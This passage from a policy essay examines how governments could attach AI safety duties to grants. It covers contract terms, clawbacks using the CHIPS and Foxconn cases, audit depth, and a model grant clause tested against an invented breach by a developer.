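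A ten-year term also suits AI, because a grant may be spent in a year while the model or data centre it paid for stays in use much longer. If the duties end with the last payment, a developer can drop its safeguards a month later. A particular AI test may be useless after a year, though, so the contract can require testing for the whole term and let the assessor update the test.

A funder can stop a recipient from moving risky work out of a grant's reach by applying the grant's safety conditions to work it doesn't fund. An institution that receives money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant DNA must apply the agency's safety guidelines to all such research it conducts, whoever pays for it. A local biosafety committee, which must include at least two members from outside the institution, reviews the work. The conditions of an AI grant could likewise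 cover every frontier model the developer trains, which would have closed the second gap in the federal-land order.

Not all biology rules apply so broadly. In October 2022, Boston University faced criticism for an experiment that combined parts of two Covid-19 variants. NIH officials said they had not known about it in advance. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, but the university said it had no duty to tell its federal funder because it had paid for the experiment with its own money. The safety review worked in that case, but the duty to inform the funder depended on which budget paid for the experiment.

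In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add stronger penalties to life-science grants. Someone who breaks the rules on dangerous research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, and the government may also hold their institution responsible. A threat to all of a university's future grants is much stronger than a threat to one. But officials may rarely impose such a severe penalty, or researchers may hide doubtful cases to avoid it, so a lighter penalty for those who report their own mistakes would help.

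### Whether conditions slow projects and favour large firms

Critics said the CHIPS programme imposed too many conditions. Among other requirements, applicants for more than $150 million had to submit a plan for their workers' childcare and agree to share unexpectedly high profits. Congress passed the act in the summer of 2022, and the department signed its first final award, to the small manufacturer Polar Semiconductor, in September 2024.

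Those two years are weak evidence against conditions in general. The department had to set up an office, write its rules and negotiate subsidies worth billions of dollars, and it did not open applications until February 2023. The chip maker TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021, before the act passed, and in 2023 it postponed the start of production because of a shortage of skilled workers. The terms may therefore have delayed the payments more than they delayed the factories.

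The federal sites are another example, because removing the conditions there did not produce quick leases. Under the January order, the government planned to announce winning companies by 30 June 2025. After the repeal, the Energy Department started again with simpler terms, and its deadlines for proposals ran from November 2025 to the end of January 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. In 2026 the government chose Amentum for its Savannah River site, but only to begin negotiating a lease, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. The January timetable was ambitious, though, and might have slipped even with the conditions in place.

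The number of conditions still matters. The January order listed ten groups of lease terms and sixteen criteria for choosing tenants, ranging from model security to waste heat. Officials who must weigh all of these have less time for each. A drafter who wants safety duties to be effective should avoid adding other worthwhile goals to the same contract.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small recipients. A $3 million safety assessment takes 0.2 percent of a $1.5 billion grant and 30 percent of a $10 million one. Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung won about $25 billion of the roughly $33 billion in final CHIPS awards by January 2025, but they would probably have dominated under any terms because advanced chip factories cost more than $10 billion each.

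Funders can reduce this burden by tying duties to the danger of the system and by paying for the assessment separately. The CHIPS programme reserved some duties for awards above $150 million, and the January order asked officials to choose at least one suitable proposal from a group of smaller organisations. Even without safety duties, a programme can favour large firms. For example, one way to qualify under the July order is to commit at least $500 million to a project.

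### Whether developers will go to a less demanding state

A developer that dislikes one government's conditions may look for a government with lighter ones. Whether it moves depends on the size of the support as well as the cost of the conditions. If a grant is worth $150 million and the conditions cost the developer $20 million, a rival state has to offer more than $130 million without conditions to attract it, and more if moving is expensive.

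The CHIPS awards suggest that companies will accept real limits for enough money. Samsung and SK Hynix, which both run large memory-chip plants in China, signed agreements that restrict their growth there for ten years. They may have expected export controls to limit that growth anyway, so they may have given up less than it seems.

Other evidence suggests that support often has little effect on where companies locate. In a 2018 review of studies of American business incentives, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that incentives changed the location decisions of 2 to 25 percent of recipients. If most recipients would have come anyway, a state can attach duties to its support without losing those companies. The studies cover many industries, however, and a data centre that can choose among five states with cheap power may be easier to lure away than a factory that needs particular suppliers.

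The risk is therefore greatest when several states offer similar sites and support. They could agree on the same few safety duties, or the national government could attach those duties to something no state can replace. Belfield suggests allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries with a certified system of AI regulation. A developer that moved would then face similar rules wherever it could get the chips. The plan relies on the small number of companies that make such chips, and he says it might take years or decades to build.

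### Why funders rarely take the money back

A clawback is meant to make a developer repay support if it breaks a condition. It gives the developer more to lose from a breach and costs the funder nothing unless one occurs. Enforcement is difficult because officials then have to choose between suing a company they once praised and compromising with it.

In 2017 Wisconsin offered Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion factory complex and 13,000 jobs. The state would pay the credits only after Foxconn had hired and invested, and could reclaim them if the company later fell short. In October 2020 the state's development agency refused the credits for 2019 because it found 281 eligible jobs, below the minimum of 520, and a much smaller plant than the contract described.

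In 2021 the state signed a new agreement instead of holding Foxconn to its original promise. The state offered up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. Foxconn escaped targets it could not meet, and the state avoided a long dispute and kept Foxconn as an employer, though a smaller one than promised. The new terms also cost the state less per job, about $55,000 instead of $219,000.

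Because the state had held back the credits, it had little to reclaim. But the local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes, which no clawback on tax credits could recover. Foxconn had, however, promised to pay property tax as if its site were worth at least $1.4 billion. That kind of guarantee is easier to enforce than a clawback, because the tax falls due without anyone having to prove a breach.

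Other funders have compromised after paying. When General Motors closed its Lordstown plant, Ohio could have demanded repayment of about $60 million in tax credits, but in 2020 it accepted $28 million and a promise of local investment. The US government gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants from Intel nine months after it signed the company's award. Officials may waive repayment because the recipient has spent the money, because jobs depend on it, or because a public fight would draw attention to their mistake. With AI, another reason is that the government may need the developer's model.

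A smaller penalty can deter a developer more than a larger one if the funder is more likely to enforce it. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance that the funder will enforce a $100 million clawback, the expected penalty is $10 million. If the funder instead holds back $30 million until an assessor approves the work, and the developer thinks it 90 percent likely that the funder will stand firm, the expected penalty is $27 million. The drafter can make enforcement more credible by requiring officials to publish their reasons for any waiver and by giving the decision to someone outside the office that made the award.

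### Checking the conditions while the policy changes

Annual inspections are too infrequent for AI models, which a developer can change in a day. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes quickly. An audit report would state its assumptions and become invalid when they no longer held. A funder could similarly ask for a signed statement of compliance each quarter and start a new check whenever the developer releases a more capable model.

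The depth of the audit matters as much as its timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second uses more internal information and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A funder shouldn't promise the public that a first-level audit would expose a developer determined to hide a fault.

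A developer may also rewrite its safety policy after the award. Suppose a three-year grant signed in 2025 had required Anthropic to follow "its published safety policy". When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, the grant would have stopped requiring it to keep that pledge. If the contract had attached the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic would still have been contractually bound by the pledge, with its exception for careless competitors.

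A frozen policy can become outdated, because old tests can become useless and the developer may find better safeguards. The contract can therefore allow changes that the assessor confirms are at least as protective. If the developer wants to weaken the policy for reasons the assessor rejects, it can give up the remaining payments and leave the programme. The public then learns that the commitment has changed and how much money the developer gave up to change it.

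From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers, which could supply some of the evidence funders need. A funder anywhere could require the audit report as a condition of payment instead of ordering a second audit of the same policy. The funder should check which version of the policy the auditor used, what period the audit covered, and whether it may see the passages the developer removed from the public version.

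The Illinois audits won't replace a funder's own checks. An auditor reviewing a company's general safety policy has no reason to count the processor-hours that one grant reserved for safety research, or to decide whether a delay deserves an extension. For awards signed before 2028, funders also need another source of evidence until the first reports arrive.

### A model clause and an invented breach

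The clause below is for a ministry that offers a developer $90 million to launch a medical model by 30 June. It uses plain language, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

1. The safety policy attached to this contract applies to every frontier model the developer trains until three years after the last payment. A change counts only if the assessor confirms in writing that it is at least as protective.
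2. The ministry's audit office chooses the assessor and pays it a fixed fee. The assessor reports to the audit office and the developer on the same day.
3. The developer receives $30 million when the assessor completes its test, whatever the result.
4. The developer receives $60 million when it launches by 30 June, after the assessor has confirmed that no serious fault remains. The date moves back by as many days as the assessor finds necessary for repairs.
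5. The developer reports any serious fault to the assessor within five working days of finding it.
6. The developer may refuse the uses listed in the annex. If the ministry needs one of them, it may end the contract but may not penalise the developer in any other way.
7. A developer that launches without the assessor's confirmation, or hides a serious fault, loses the $60 million and repays the $30 million within 90 days. Only the audit office may reduce the repayment, and it must publish its reasons.

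Suppose the assessor completes its test in April and the developer receives the first $30 million. On 12 May one of the developer's engineers finds that the model sometimes recommends a fatal dose of a common drug. Fixing this would take until August. Managers call the fault minor, and on 20 May they publish a new policy under which it no longer counts as serious. On 28 June they open a "limited preview" to 50,000 patients. In July the assessor finds the engineer's message about the fault.

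The new policy has no effect because the assessor never confirmed it. The developer also missed the deadline for reporting the fault, so point 7 applies. The preview is harder to judge because the developer will argue that it was not a launch, and the clause doesn't define "launch". The drafter should define a launch as giving access to anyone outside the company except the assessor and government testers.

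With that repair, the ministry can compare the developer's choices. If waiting until August would have cost the developer $40 million in sales, breaking the rules saves that amount but costs $90 million, leaving it $50 million worse off. Even if the audit office waives the repayment, the developer loses the $60 million it has not yet received and is $20 million worse off.

If waiting would cost $100 million in sales, the developer still gains $10 million by launching early, or $40 million if it avoids repayment. The clause would not stop the early launch, but without the grant the developer would gain the full $100 million.
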